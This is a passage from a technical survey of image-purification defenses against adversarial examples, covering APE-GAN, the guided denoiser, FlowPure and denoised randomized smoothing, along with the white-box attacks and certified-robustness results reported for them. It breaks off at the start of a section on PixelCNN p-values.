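The review's explanation is that attacks on color photographs can be so small that their reconstruction error looks normal, and that the reformer is meant to handle these. In its CIFAR-10 tests, the detector flagged 0.4% of FGSM images computed on a different classifier at a budget of 8/255, 2.4% at 16/255 and 100% at 32/255. The reformer would have to repair almost everything at the two smaller budgets, and the review did not test whether it does. Meng and Chen's 99.9% against FGSM at a budget of 0.025, or about 6/255, is hard to reconcile with these numbers unless their detectors behaved very differently.

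*KoALA* (2025) proposes a detector, uses MagNet as a baseline, and reports that MagNet detects few PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

Researchers have since also used reconstruction error to tell AI-generated images from photographs. An autoencoder from an image generator tends to reproduce generated images more closely than real ones, so a small error suggests a fake, whereas MagNet treats a large error as suspicious. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer (2026), in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, attacked three such detectors with changes too small to see. The changes increased the reconstruction error, so the detectors took generated images for real ones. Images made to fool one detector also fooled the others.

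## APE-GAN and the guided denoiser: networks trained to remove an attack

MagNet's autoencoders train only on clean images, so any effect they have on an attack is a by-product. A more direct approach is to attack a set of clean images and train a network to turn each attacked image back into its original. Gu and Rigazio did this with handwritten digits in 2014. In 2017, two groups in Beijing built larger versions, one using a generative adversarial network and the other using the classifier's internal features.

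A network trained on such pairs learns about particular attacks as well as clean data, which helps if the attacker uses similar attacks. But the pairs come from attacks on the classifier alone, so they include no attacks by someone who knows about the cleaning network.

### APE-GAN's generator and discriminator

The generator in *APE-GAN* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2017) takes an attacked image instead of the usual latent code and returns a cleaned image of the same size. The version for MNIST and CIFAR-10 has only four layers, two that shrink the image to a quarter of its width and height and two that enlarge it again. A second network, the discriminator, receives clean originals and the generator's outputs and estimates the probability that each image is an original.

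Write $x'$ for the attacked image, $x$ for the original, $G$ for the generator and $D$ for the discriminator. The generator minimizes

$$l_{ape} = 0.7\, l_{mse} + 0.3\, l_{adv}.$$

The first term is the mean squared difference between the pixels of $G(x')$ and those of $x$. The second is $1 - \log D(G(x'))$, added up over the images, which falls as the discriminator becomes more convinced that the cleaned image is an original. The two networks train in alternation, with two generator updates for each discriminator update, because the discriminator otherwise learns too fast. (The printed discriminator loss, $-\sum[\log D(x) + \log D(G(x'))]$, must contain a slip, since it would reward the discriminator for calling every image an original. The usual second term is $\log(1 - D(G(x')))$.)

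Shen and colleagues made all the attacked training images with FGSM, the one-step attack, using a budget of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.1 on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 on ImageNet, and then tested seven attacks. Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack gave the undefended MNIST classifier an error rate of 100%, which cleaning cut to 1.5%. The error rate fell from 100% to 30.5% on CIFAR-10, where the classifier already got 20.2% of clean images wrong, and from 99.7% to 26.1% on ImageNet. On clean images, the defense raised error rates by only 0.4 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on ImageNet. Attacks that change a few pixels strongly were harder to remove. The L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack still caused error rates of 27.0% on MNIST and 46.9% on CIFAR-10 after cleaning.

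On ImageNet, the generator had a higher error rate against FGSM (40.1%), the only attack it had trained on, than against the L2 attack (26.1%). This is probably because Shen and colleagues ran the L2 attack at confidence 0, so nearly any disturbance can flip the label back, whereas FGSM uses its whole perturbation budget. They also had to store the attacked images as floating-point numbers, because rounding to the 256 levels of an ordinary image file seriously degraded them. Surviving an attack that rounding can spoil is weak evidence that a defense works.

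The protection also weakened when perturbations exceeded the training budget. On MNIST, the error rate under FGSM rose from 2.8% at the training budget of 0.3 to 21.0% at 0.4. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 26.4% at 0.1 to 45.2% at 0.2. Adding APE-GAN to an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier raised the error rate from 12.2% to 23.7% at a budget of 0.1, but lowered it from 72.6% to 26.5% against a two-step attack.

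Shen and colleagues said they aimed to resist white-box attacks, in which the attacker has complete access to the classifier. The seven attacks were all oblivious, meaning that none took the generator into account. They released their code with the paper and invited others to break the defense.

### Attacking the generator and the classifier together

Carlini and Wagner took up the invitation more or less by accident. They were working on MagNet, noticed that APE-GAN was very similar, and analyzed it too. Their attack needed one change. The term that measures whether the wrong class $t$ is winning now uses the classifier's scores for the cleaned image:

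$$\ell(x') = \max\big(\max_{i \neq t} Z(G(x'))_i - Z(G(x'))_t,\ 0\big).$$

The rest of the attack was the same as before. Unlike the attack on MagNet, it needed no trained copies because the attacker had the generator itself.

The attack produced the chosen wrong label on every image. With the defense, the average L2 change rose from 2.04 to 2.17 on MNIST, an increase of 6%, and from 0.43 to 0.72 on CIFAR-10, an increase of 67%. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a change of 0.72 is still only about 3 steps out of 255 per color value.

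To find out why the generator failed, Carlini and Wagner measured how far the images were from the originals before and after cleaning. The average distance was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for the cleaned ones, so the generator had added to the damage. They don't say which dataset these distances come from, and 4.3 is about twice the average change they report for MNIST, so only the comparison between 4.3 and 5.8 is informative. In their pictures, faint lines in the attacked images become more pronounced after cleaning.

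The longer distance does not by itself prove that $G$ fails to project. Even an exact projection can up to double an attacked image's distance from the original, and here the distance grew only 1.35 times, from 4.3 to 5.8. But the figures do contradict the design's assumption that cleaning brings an attacked image closer to the original. $G$ had learned to do that for FGSM images, but its training did not limit what it does to an image chosen to mislead it.

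### Why a small leftover error can undo the cleaning

Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, worked on ImageNet from the start. They first trained a denoiser to minimize the sum of absolute pixel differences between the cleaned image and the original. This setup resembled APE-GAN without the discriminator.

They tried two architectures. A denoising autoencoder squeezes the whole image through a narrow middle layer, which loses fine detail, and it cut accuracy on clean images from 76.7% to 58.3%. The other was a U-Net, a network that also shrinks and re-enlarges the image but has side connections that carry detail from each shrinking stage to the enlarging stage of the same size. Its output is an estimate of the adversarial noise, $d\hat{x}$, and the cleaned image is

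$$\hat{x} = x' - d\hat{x}.$$

Predicting the noise is easier than reconstructing the image, since an output of zero leaves the input unchanged. The U-Net kept accuracy on clean images at 75.3%.

It also removed most of the attack, as measured by pixel error. With an attack budget of 16/255, the attacked images differed from the originals by an average of 0.0437 per pixel value, and the cleaned images by 0.0164. Yet the classifier's accuracy on the cleaned images was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% it reached with no defense. The autoencoder left more than twice as much pixel error, but accuracy with it was 36.7%.

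The U-Net changed clean images by 0.0150 on average, almost as much as the error it left in attacked images, yet the classifier still labeled 75.3% of the denoised clean images correctly. The classifier's accuracy differed by more than 60 points between these two sets of images, even though both were at nearly the same pixel distance from their originals. The direction of the leftover error therefore affects accuracy far more than its size does.

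The attacker computes the change from the classifier's gradient, so it points in the direction in which the classifier's score is most sensitive, and shrinking it does not alter that direction. FGSM shifts a linear classifier's score in proportion to the number of pixel values $n$, while random changes of the same size per pixel mostly cancel and shift it roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. For an image with 150,528 values, the FGSM shift is therefore about 388 times as large as the random one. If a denoiser shrank the change by 90%, the remainder would still shift the score about 39 times as much as full-strength random noise.

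In a deep network, each layer can enlarge the error that it receives from the layer below. An increase of 15% per layer would multiply the error sixteenfold over 20 layers. Liao and colleagues measured this growth by comparing the activations $f_l$ of layer $l$ on a changed image $x_p$ and on the original:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x_p) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}.$$

They averaged the error over 30 attacked images. After pixel-level cleaning, the error started small but grew from layer to layer. At the top layer, it was close to that of the uncleaned attack and much higher than that of random noise. They called this growth the error amplification effect.

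### Training the denoiser on the classifier's reactions

Their remedy was to measure the error at the top of the classifier. The high-level representation guided denoiser keeps the same U-Net but minimizes

$$L = \|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|_1,$$

where $f_l$ comes from a late layer of the classifier, whose weights stay fixed. There are three versions. The feature-guided denoiser compares the outputs of the last convolutional layer, and the logit-guided denoiser compares the raw class scores. The label-guided version drops the comparison and minimizes the classifier's ordinary loss on the cleaned image, so it is the only one that needs the true labels.

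Liao and colleagues built the training set from 30,000 ImageNet pictures, attacking each one in seven ways. They used FGSM and iterative attacks of two to eight steps on three networks, separately or together, with perturbation budgets from 1 to 16 out of 255. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of Inception v3, which also guided the denoisers. It compares the denoisers with ensemble adversarial training, which trains the classifier itself on attacks computed against other networks.

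| Defense | Clean | Attacks on Inception v3, alone or in a group: 4/255 | Same: 16/255 | Attacks on Inception v4: 4/255 | Same: 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 | 61.2 | 41.0 |
| Pixel-guided U-Net | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 | 67.5 | 55.7 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 | 72.4 | 62.0 |
| Feature-guided | 76.1 | 73.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 71.8 |
| Logit-guided | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 | 75.1 | 72.2 |
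| Label-guided | 74.9 | 75.8 | 73.2 | 74.5 | 71.1 |

Changing the loss raised accuracy on the hardest test from 13.8% for the pixel-guided version to 69.2%, with the same network and training images. The label-guided denoiser did better on weakly attacked images (75.8%) than on clean ones (74.9%), which may mean that it had learned to use clues about the label in the attack itself.

The denoiser also worked with a classifier and on image classes that were not used in its training. A denoiser guided by Inception v3 raised the accuracy of a ResNet, which has a different architecture, from 38.4% to 71.7% at 16/255. A denoiser guided by the ResNet itself reached 72.9%. Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser on 750 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and attacked pictures from the other 250. It raised accuracy on those pictures from 15.3% to 65.7% at 16/255.

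The guided denoiser does not learn to restore the original image, however. Its cleaned images contained more pixel noise than the attacked ones. Liao and colleagues plotted the noise that the denoiser subtracts against the noise that the attacker had added, and found a slope greater than 1. Perfect restoration would give a slope of exactly 1. They concluded that the denoiser partly cancels the attack and partly adds a helpful perturbation of its own, and called it an "anti-adversarial transformer". This is very different from projection onto the data manifold, because the output can be farther from the clean data than the input was. The same can happen with APE-GAN under attack, but the guided denoiser moves the image in a direction that favors the correct class.

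### The 2017 competition

The denoiser's reputation comes largely from a contest that Google Brain ran at NIPS 2017, a leading machine-learning conference. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes the rules. Teams submitted attack or defense programs. An attack program received a clean image and an L-infinity budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 out of 255, and had to return an altered image without querying any of the defenses. The organizers then ran every defense on every attacked image, using 5,000 pictures that no team had seen, and scored each defense by its average accuracy over all the attacks.

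The entry from Liao's team used four pre-trained classifiers, each with its own feature-guided denoiser, and averaged the classifiers' scores. The team trained the denoisers on 14 kinds of attack. The entry finished first of 107 defenses with a score of 95.3%. The runner-up scored 92.4% and took more than twice as much computing time.

These rules favored a denoiser trained on known attacks, because attackers had to guess at the defenses and rely on transfer. The average also included 65 targeted attacks alongside 91 untargeted ones, and targeted attacks transferred badly, so many of the images posed little threat. An average counts every attack equally, but a real attacker would pick the most successful one. Against the most effective attack, the winning defense classified only 11.8% of the images correctly, a figure that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) also highlights. The entry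 with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, finished 24th with an average of 87.2%.

*Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (2018) soon introduced an attack that transfers better, which randomly resizes and pads the image before each gradient step. In the paper's tests, it fooled the top three defenses and the official baselines 73.0% of the time on average, compared with 66.4% for the attack that had won the competition.

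*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (Naseer, Khan and colleagues, 2020) reports how often attacks with a budget of 16/255 fooled the guided denoiser alone. FGSM images computed on four other networks fooled it 4.9% of the time. The momentum attack, which Liao's team had used to win both attack tracks of the competition, fooled it 38.6% of the time. An attack that combines random resizing with gradients averaged over shifted copies of the image fooled the denoiser 82.6% of the time and APE-GAN 74.5% of the time. None of these attacks used the denoiser. So the competition, which seemed to establish black-box robustness, established only robustness to the transfer attacks of 2017.

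### White-box attack on the guided denoiser

The guided denoiser was one of two white-box defenses presented in 2018 at CVPR, the main computer-vision conference. Athalye and Carlini (2018) tested both in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, using the code and trained models their inventors had released. The denoiser has no random or non-differentiable parts, so they applied ordinary PGD to the denoiser and classifier as one network. With a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%. Targeted attacks produced the chosen wrong label on every image. Liao and colleagues had reported about 75% accuracy at the same budget for attacks computed without the denoiser.

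This did not refute Liao and colleagues' measurements, but their abstract would mislead anyone who takes "white-box" in its usual sense. They write there that the defended classifier is "more robust to either white-box or black-box adversarial attacks", but concede in a footnote that their white-box attacks "should be called oblivious attacks" under Carlini and Wagner's definition. They never tested an attacker who knew about the denoiser, and they considered black-box attacks the more realistic danger. In 2025, Chattopadhyay and colleagues still described the denoiser as making a classifier more robust against both kinds of attack.

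Athalye and Carlini quote the footnote and reject it as a justification. They explain that Carlini and Wagner introduced the category of oblivious attacks to show that some defenses fail even against an extremely weak attacker, not as a goal for defenses to meet. Many earlier defenses had already met it, and any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place. Even a black-box attacker, they add, may know which defense is in use and lack only its exact parameters.

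### A purifier trained without labels or a target classifier

Naseer and colleagues thought that earlier cleaning networks failed because they had learned the attacks of particular classifiers. Their Neural Representation Purifier trains on attacks that involve no labels and no decision boundary. The attack takes a fixed network $F$, pre-trained on ImageNet, and looks for a change within the budget that moves the image's internal features as far as possible from those of the original:

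$$\max_{x'} \ d\big(F(x)_n,\, F(x')_n\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \epsilon,$$

where $F(x)_n$ stands for the activations of layer $n$ and $d$ is a distance. It starts from a noisy copy of $x$, because the distance from $x$ to itself is zero and would give the search no direction. Naseer and colleagues used an early-middle layer of a VGG network, whose attacks transferred best to other models.

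The purifier $P$ learns to reverse this. Its loss combines the feature distance between $P(x')$ and $x$, the pixel distance, and a GAN term from a critic trained to distinguish cleaned images from originals. The feature term matters most, and training did not converge to a useful result without it. Unlike the guided denoiser, $P$ has no shortcut connection from input to output, because one could carry the attack through. Training used 25,000 unlabeled images and took 28 hours on four GPUs.

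The combined transfer attack succeeded 82.6% of the time against the guided denoiser and 31.9% of the time against the purifier. The purifier also protected object detection and image segmentation networks without further training.

Two further tests involved attackers who knew about the purifier. In the gray-box test, the attacker trained a similar purifier and used it to craft images for the real one. These images fooled one adversarially trained classifier 16% to 19% of the time. When neither the attacker nor the classifier used a purifier, the rate was 48%. In the white-box test, Naseer and colleagues added a random step before purification and ran ten iterations of PGD toward random wrong labels. Accuracy on ImageNet was 63.0% at a budget of 16/255, compared with 55.7% for a large adversarially trained network.

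Both attacks used BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation), which runs the real defense forward but replaces its gradient with that of something simpler. BPDA is meant for defenses with no usable gradient, but the purifier is a neural network with an exact one, so the approximation made the attacks weaker. Ten steps is also few against a randomized defense, and with 1,000 classes, a randomly chosen wrong label is much harder to reach than any wrong label. The 63.0% is best read as an upper limit, and no better attack had yet been tried.

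### Cleaning networks that weaken a robust classifier

In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) ran stronger tests on APE-GAN, the guided denoiser and Naseer's purifier. They put each network in front of CIFAR-10 classifiers that already had some robustness from adversarial training, then attacked the network and classifier together with a budget of 8/255. Their attacks included AutoAttack, a standard set of several strong attacks.

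Each defense cut the classifier's accuracy under AutoAttack by more than half, from 44.1% with no defense to 16.4% with APE-GAN, 17.4% with the guided denoiser and 18.5% with Naseer's purifier. Gu and Rigazio had seen the same effect with their stacked autoencoder in 2014. The added network gives the attacker more layers that can amplify a small change, and those layers have not been trained against such an attack.

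Zhou and colleagues also repeated the comparison that Carlini and Wagner had made for APE-GAN. The average L1 distance from the original images was 7.51 for attacked images and 18.68 for cleaned ones. Cleaning increased the distance by a factor of about 2.5, but an exact projection could at most double it, so these networks are not even approximately projecting under a white-box attack.

Zhou and colleagues first blamed the training pairs. All three networks had learned from adversarial images computed without the cleaning network. This was true even of Naseer's purifier, because its training attack targets only the fixed network $F$ and so never adapts to the purifier. Zhou and colleagues retrained APE-GAN and the guided denoiser on attacks against the cleaning network and classifier together, recomputing the attacks as training went on. Robustness improved a good deal but stayed below that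 of the bare classifier.

They then designed a purifier whose loss also penalizes wrong labels under attack and shifts in the classifier's features. Although it was trained specifically against this threat and was the best attack-trained purifier in the comparison, it reached 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 44.1% for the classifier alone. Its clean accuracy was 79.0%, within about a point of the other defenses. On three other adversarially trained classifiers, it lowered robustness by between half a point and three points in most tests.

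### A recent version, tested both ways

Collaert, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *FlowPure*, rebuilt the idea with a newer kind of generative model, a continuous normalizing flow. It moves an image along a path in small steps, and a network $v$ gives the direction and speed at each point. For an attacked image $x_0$ and its original $x_1$, the path is the straight line $x_t = (1-t)x_0 + t x_1$, with $t$ running from 0 to 1, and training minimizes

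$$\|v(x_t, t) - (x_1 - x_0)\|^2.$$

The target $x_1 - x_0$ is the adversarial noise with its sign reversed, which is also what the U-Net of Liao and colleagues had to predict. Unlike the U-Net, FlowPure removes the noise gradually and can correct its estimate along the way.

Against an oblivious attacker, FlowPure works better than any defense from 2017. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 0.04%, and the version of FlowPure trained on PGD images restored it to 92.2%. Accuracy on clean images was 96.0%, compared with 95.8% for the classifier alone. But the defense still depended on knowing the attack. On CIFAR-100, the version trained on PGD kept 52.9% accuracy under PGD, while the one trained on Carlini and Wagner's attack kept 28.7%.

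DiffHammer, an attack built for purifiers of this general type, had full access to the purifier and reduced the PGD-trained version's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 1.2%. BPDA, which uses approximate gradients, reduced it only to 13.3%. This gap is a reason to distrust the BPDA results for Naseer's purifier, because those tests used approximate gradients even though exact ones were available.

Collaert and colleagues also trained a version of FlowPure on random noise instead of attacked images. It adds noise to the input and then removes it, as diffusion purifiers do. It lost about six points on clean images but kept 43.1% accuracy under DiffHammer, or 21.9% if the attacker could submit each image ten times and needed to succeed only once. The diffusion purifiers they tested showed the same pattern. DiffPure, which is not trained on attacks, kept 40.6%, while ADBM, which fine-tunes a diffusion model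 on adversarial noise, kept 32.4%. In these tests, training on attacks helped against attackers unaware of the purifier but not against those who could attack it directly. Part of the noise-trained FlowPure's advantage may come from its randomness, which the attack-trained version lacks.

Collaert and colleagues accept that no purifier they tested is useful in practice against an attacker with full access, but argue that researchers should give more weight to the oblivious case. They point out that many companies now deploy classifiers whose weights anyone can download, and that an attacker who has the weights may not know there is a purifier in front of the classifier. This is a better argument for the oblivious setting than Liao and colleagues had, but Athalye and Carlini's objection still applies, because the protection lasts only until the attacker suspects a purifier. An attacker who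 suspects one and trains a copy, which was enough to defeat MagNet, falls between the oblivious and full-access cases that Collaert and colleagues tested.

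## Denoised smoothing: a denoiser with a provable guarantee

The guided denoiser failed once an attacker could compute gradients through it and the classifier together. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) also put a trained denoiser in front of an unchanged classifier, but their defense comes with a proof that no attack within a stated distance of the input can change the label. The defender adds a large amount of random noise to the image, and the denoiser only has to remove that noise, not the attack.

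### A majority vote over noisy copies

The proof belongs to a method called randomized smoothing. Take any classifier $f$, make many copies of the input $x$, add different Gaussian noise to each copy, and let $f$ label them all. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the most common label:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \ P\big(f(x + \delta) = c\big), \qquad \delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each pixel value, on the 0-to-1 scale. Others had already proved guarantees for this method, but Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible one. Let $\underline{p_A}$ be a lower bound on the probability that $f$ gives a noisy copy the winning label, and suppose it is above one half. Then $g$ gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

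$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\underline{p_A} = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or about 0.32.

The noisy copies of $x$ form a round cloud of points. An attack that adds a change $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud by the length of $\delta$ and leaves its shape alone. Suppose that 90% of the original cloud gets label A. The classifier that would lose the most votes for A after the shift is one with a flat boundary at right angles to it. To keep 90% of the cloud on A's side, that boundary must lie 1.28 standard deviations, or 0.32, from the center. After the shift, A's share of the votes is

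$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\underline{p_A}) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

This is 68% for a shift of 0.2 and 50% for a shift of 0.32. No other classifier with the same votes at $x$ can give A a smaller share, so A wins for every shift shorter than 0.32. The radius cannot be larger without further knowledge of $f$, because the flat-boundary classifier changes its answer for any longer shift.

The theorem assumes nothing about $f$, which can be a network of any size or several networks in a row.

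### Counting the votes

Nobody can compute the exact probability for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues' procedure first classifies 100 noisy copies of the input to pick the likely top class. It then classifies 100,000 new noisy copies, counts how many fall in that class, and uses a standard statistical formula to turn the count into a lower bound on the probability. This bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If it is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

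Even when all $n$ copies get the same label, the number of copies limits the radius, because the lower bound on that label's probability at this confidence level is $0.001^{1/n}$. For 10,000 copies the bound is 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.80 at σ = 0.25. Using ten times as many copies raises the radius only to 0.95. Certifying larger distances therefore takes stronger noise, which hides more of the picture.

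Researchers report certified accuracy at a radius $r$, which is the share of test images that $g$ labels correctly with a certified radius of at least $r$. A classifier that labels every image "cat" would score 10% on CIFAR-10 at every radius, so a certified accuracy near 10% on that dataset doesn't show that a defense works.

### Adding the denoiser

Ordinary classifiers do badly in this vote because they were not trained on images this noisy. On an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, noise with σ = 0.25 has an L2 length of about 97, roughly 300 times the radius of 0.32 in the example. When Salman and colleagues smoothed a standard ResNet-50 directly, its certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 4%. Cohen and colleagues had solved this by training the classifier itself on noisy images, which requires a new classifier for each noise level.

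Salman and colleagues kept the pretrained classifier $f$ and instead trained a denoiser $D$ for each noise level. Smoothing now takes the majority vote over the outputs of $f(D(x + \delta))$, and the theorem still applies because it holds for any function.

They tried two losses. The pixel loss is the squared difference between the denoised image and the clean original. The stability loss compares the classifier's output on the denoised image with the label the classifier gives the clean original, so it needs no human labels. It closely resembles the loss of the label-guided denoiser, with Gaussian noise in place of attacks. Training on ImageNet with the stability loss alone would have taken too much computation, so they trained with the pixel loss first and then fine-tuned with the stability loss. The first stage took about 9 hours on four GPUs, and fine-tuning through a ResNet-50 took another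 42. Fine-tuning left strange artifacts in the images but raised certified accuracy.

The stability loss requires gradients from the classifier. A company can compute these for its own model, but a customer of an online service cannot, so Salman and colleagues also trained denoisers using substitute classifiers. They call the two situations "white-box" and "black-box", referring to the defender's access to the classifier, not to what the attacker knows.

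The table gives certified accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10. Each figure comes from the best noise level for that radius.

| What votes | ImageNet, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained classifier alone | 32 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| With a denoiser trained on substitutes | 48 | 31 | 12 | 45 | 20 | 13 |
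| With a denoiser trained through the classifier | 50 | 33 | 14 | 56 | 41 | 19 |
| Classifier retrained on noisy images | 62 | 52 | 39 | 59 | 45 | 21 |

On CIFAR-10, a denoiser trained through the classifier does nearly as well as retraining the classifier. On ImageNet, it falls 12 points short at the smallest radius and 25 points short at radius 1.0. Training on substitute classifiers instead lowers certified accuracy by only about two more points on ImageNet, but by 21 points on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5. At radius 1.0, the CIFAR-10 denoiser trained on substitutes reaches 13%, barely better than always predicting the same class, and it gets only 21% of clean images right.

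Salman and colleagues also tested the method on four commercial image-recognition services, from Microsoft Azure, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are secret. They denoised the noisy copies before sending them and took each service's top-ranked label as its vote. Both kinds of denoiser gave higher certified accuracy than smoothing the services directly, and the fine-tuned ones generally did best. But the test was small, using 100 ImageNet images and, for budget reasons, only 100 noisy copies of each. With so few copies, even a unanimous vote at σ = 0.25 certifies a radius of no more than 0.375. Sending 1,000 copies raises that limit to 0.62, and certified accuracy on Azure's service rose when they tried this.

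### Why full knowledge does not break the proof

An attacker who knows the denoiser and the classifier can still compute gradients through both and find individual images that the pair misclassifies. Such images do not invalidate the guarantee, because the proof covers every function that has the same vote shares around $x$, including the worst case, which has a flat decision boundary. If the denoiser handles some noisy images badly, the correct label loses votes and the certified radius shrinks or the procedure abstains, but any certificates it issues are still valid.

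The guarantee therefore requires only that the denoiser make images with Gaussian noise recognizable to the classifier, not that it find the data manifold. The defender can measure how well it does this by counting the classifier's votes. MagNet and the guided denoiser offered no comparable measurement, because their success depended on the attack used against them.

The guarantee requires unpredictable noise, because an attacker who knew which noisy copies the defender would draw could attack that finite set. The certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, not that it is correct. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote close to a tie, so a defender who draws a limited number of copies often abstains.

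### What the guarantee costs

Certifying one ImageNet image with 100,000 copies took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds on a single GPU. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the validation set takes over 1,500 GPU-hours, according to *RRISE* (2026), which proposes predicting the radius with far fewer passes. Labeling an image without certifying it took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier abstained on 12% of clean images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

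The certified distances are also short. According to Cohen and colleagues, an L2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The white-box attack on the guided denoiser could change every value by up to 4/255. On an image with 150,528 values, that can add up to an L2 change of 6.1, but even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies at σ = 1 certifies only 3.8, so none of these certificates covers every change the attack could make. They cover more on small images. Carlini and Wagner needed an average L2 change of 0.45 to defeat MagNet on CIFAR-10, and a certificate at radius 0.5 guarantees that no change of that size alters the prediction.

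Clean accuracy falls as the noise grows, though it falls less with better models. With the denoiser trained through the ResNet-50, the version that did best at radius 0.25 classified 67% of clean ImageNet images correctly, and the version that did best at radius 1.0 classified 38% correctly.

### Diffusion models as denoisers, and results up to 2026

A diffusion model generates images and is trained to remove Gaussian noise of many strengths, so it can serve as the denoiser without further training. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) paired one with a large pretrained classifier and certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0, compared with Salman and colleagues' 33% and 14%. The classifier's own accuracy of 88.6% fell to 82.8% at the lowest noise level and 60.0% at the highest. A stronger classifier explains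 part of the gain. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on a larger dataset and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Both were well above the earlier 41%.

Diffusion models normally remove noise over many steps, adding a little fresh noise at each one. Carlini and colleagues used a single step, which gives blurrier images that classifiers recognize more often. The full process produced realistic images but invented details, sometimes turning the object into something else. Any defense that projects inputs onto a generative model also risks producing a realistic image of the wrong object. In a further test, a multi-step method that adds no fresh noise did better than the single step, so the fresh noise probably caused the full process's errors.

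Work from 2025 mainly raised certified accuracy at larger radii or cut computing time, usually by retraining the classifier. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, fine-tuned the classifier on noise chosen to make the denoiser's errors as misleading as possible. They certified 74% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 100 images, so their three-point lead over Carlini and colleagues at radius 0.5 could be chance, but their lead at 3.0, where Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, is too large for that. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to replace both the denoiser and the classifier. It certified 62.6% of images at radius 0.5 and took 6 seconds per image. When they reran the diffusion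 method with a classifier of similar size, it certified 61.0% and took almost four minutes per image.

Choosing the noise level remains a problem. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) reran the diffusion method on ImageNet. With σ = 0.5, it certified 64.4% at radius 0.5 but nothing at radius 2.0. With σ = 1.0, it certified 47.8% and 24.0%. They then trained a second smoothed network to choose the noise level for each image, which gave 60.6% and 17.0%. This covers both radii with one system, but the better fixed noise level still certified more at each radius.

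Certificates that don't use random noise are further behind on ImageNet. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input, so its certificates have no chance of error and do not require thousands of noisy copies of each image. Their largest model, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0 and classified 41.0% of clean images correctly.

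## Testing whether adversarial images are improbable under PixelCNN

PixelDefend moves an image to a more probable one nearby. Unlike denoised smoothing, it relies on an assumption about where adversarial images lie, which Song and colleagues tested before building the defense. They hypothesized that adversarial images fall where training data are rare, so the classifier has had little chance to learn how to handle them. They trained the generative model PixelCNN on clean images and used it to measure how probable attacked images are.

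### Bits per dimension

For each color value in turn, PixelCNN outputs 256 probabilities, one per possible level, based on all the values before it. The image's probability is the product of the probabilities of the levels that actually occur. A CIFAR-10 image has $n = 3{,}072$ values, so this product is extremely small, and researchers report the average number of bits per value instead:

$$\mathrm{BPD}(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\log_2 p(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log_2 p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1}).$$

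An image with fewer bits per dimension (BPD) is more probable under the model. A model that gave all 256 pixel levels equal probability would score 8. Song and colleagues' PixelCNN averaged 3.0 on CIFAR-10 test images, which corresponds to a probability of one in eight for each correct level.

An increase of 0.01 in BPD adds 31 bits over the whole image and makes it about 1.8 billion times less probable. Clean images vary in BPD by far more than 0.01, and 175 of the 10,000 clean test images scored above 4.5. An attacked image can therefore be many orders of magnitude less probable than its original and still have an ordinary BPD for a clean image.

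### A p-value from ranks

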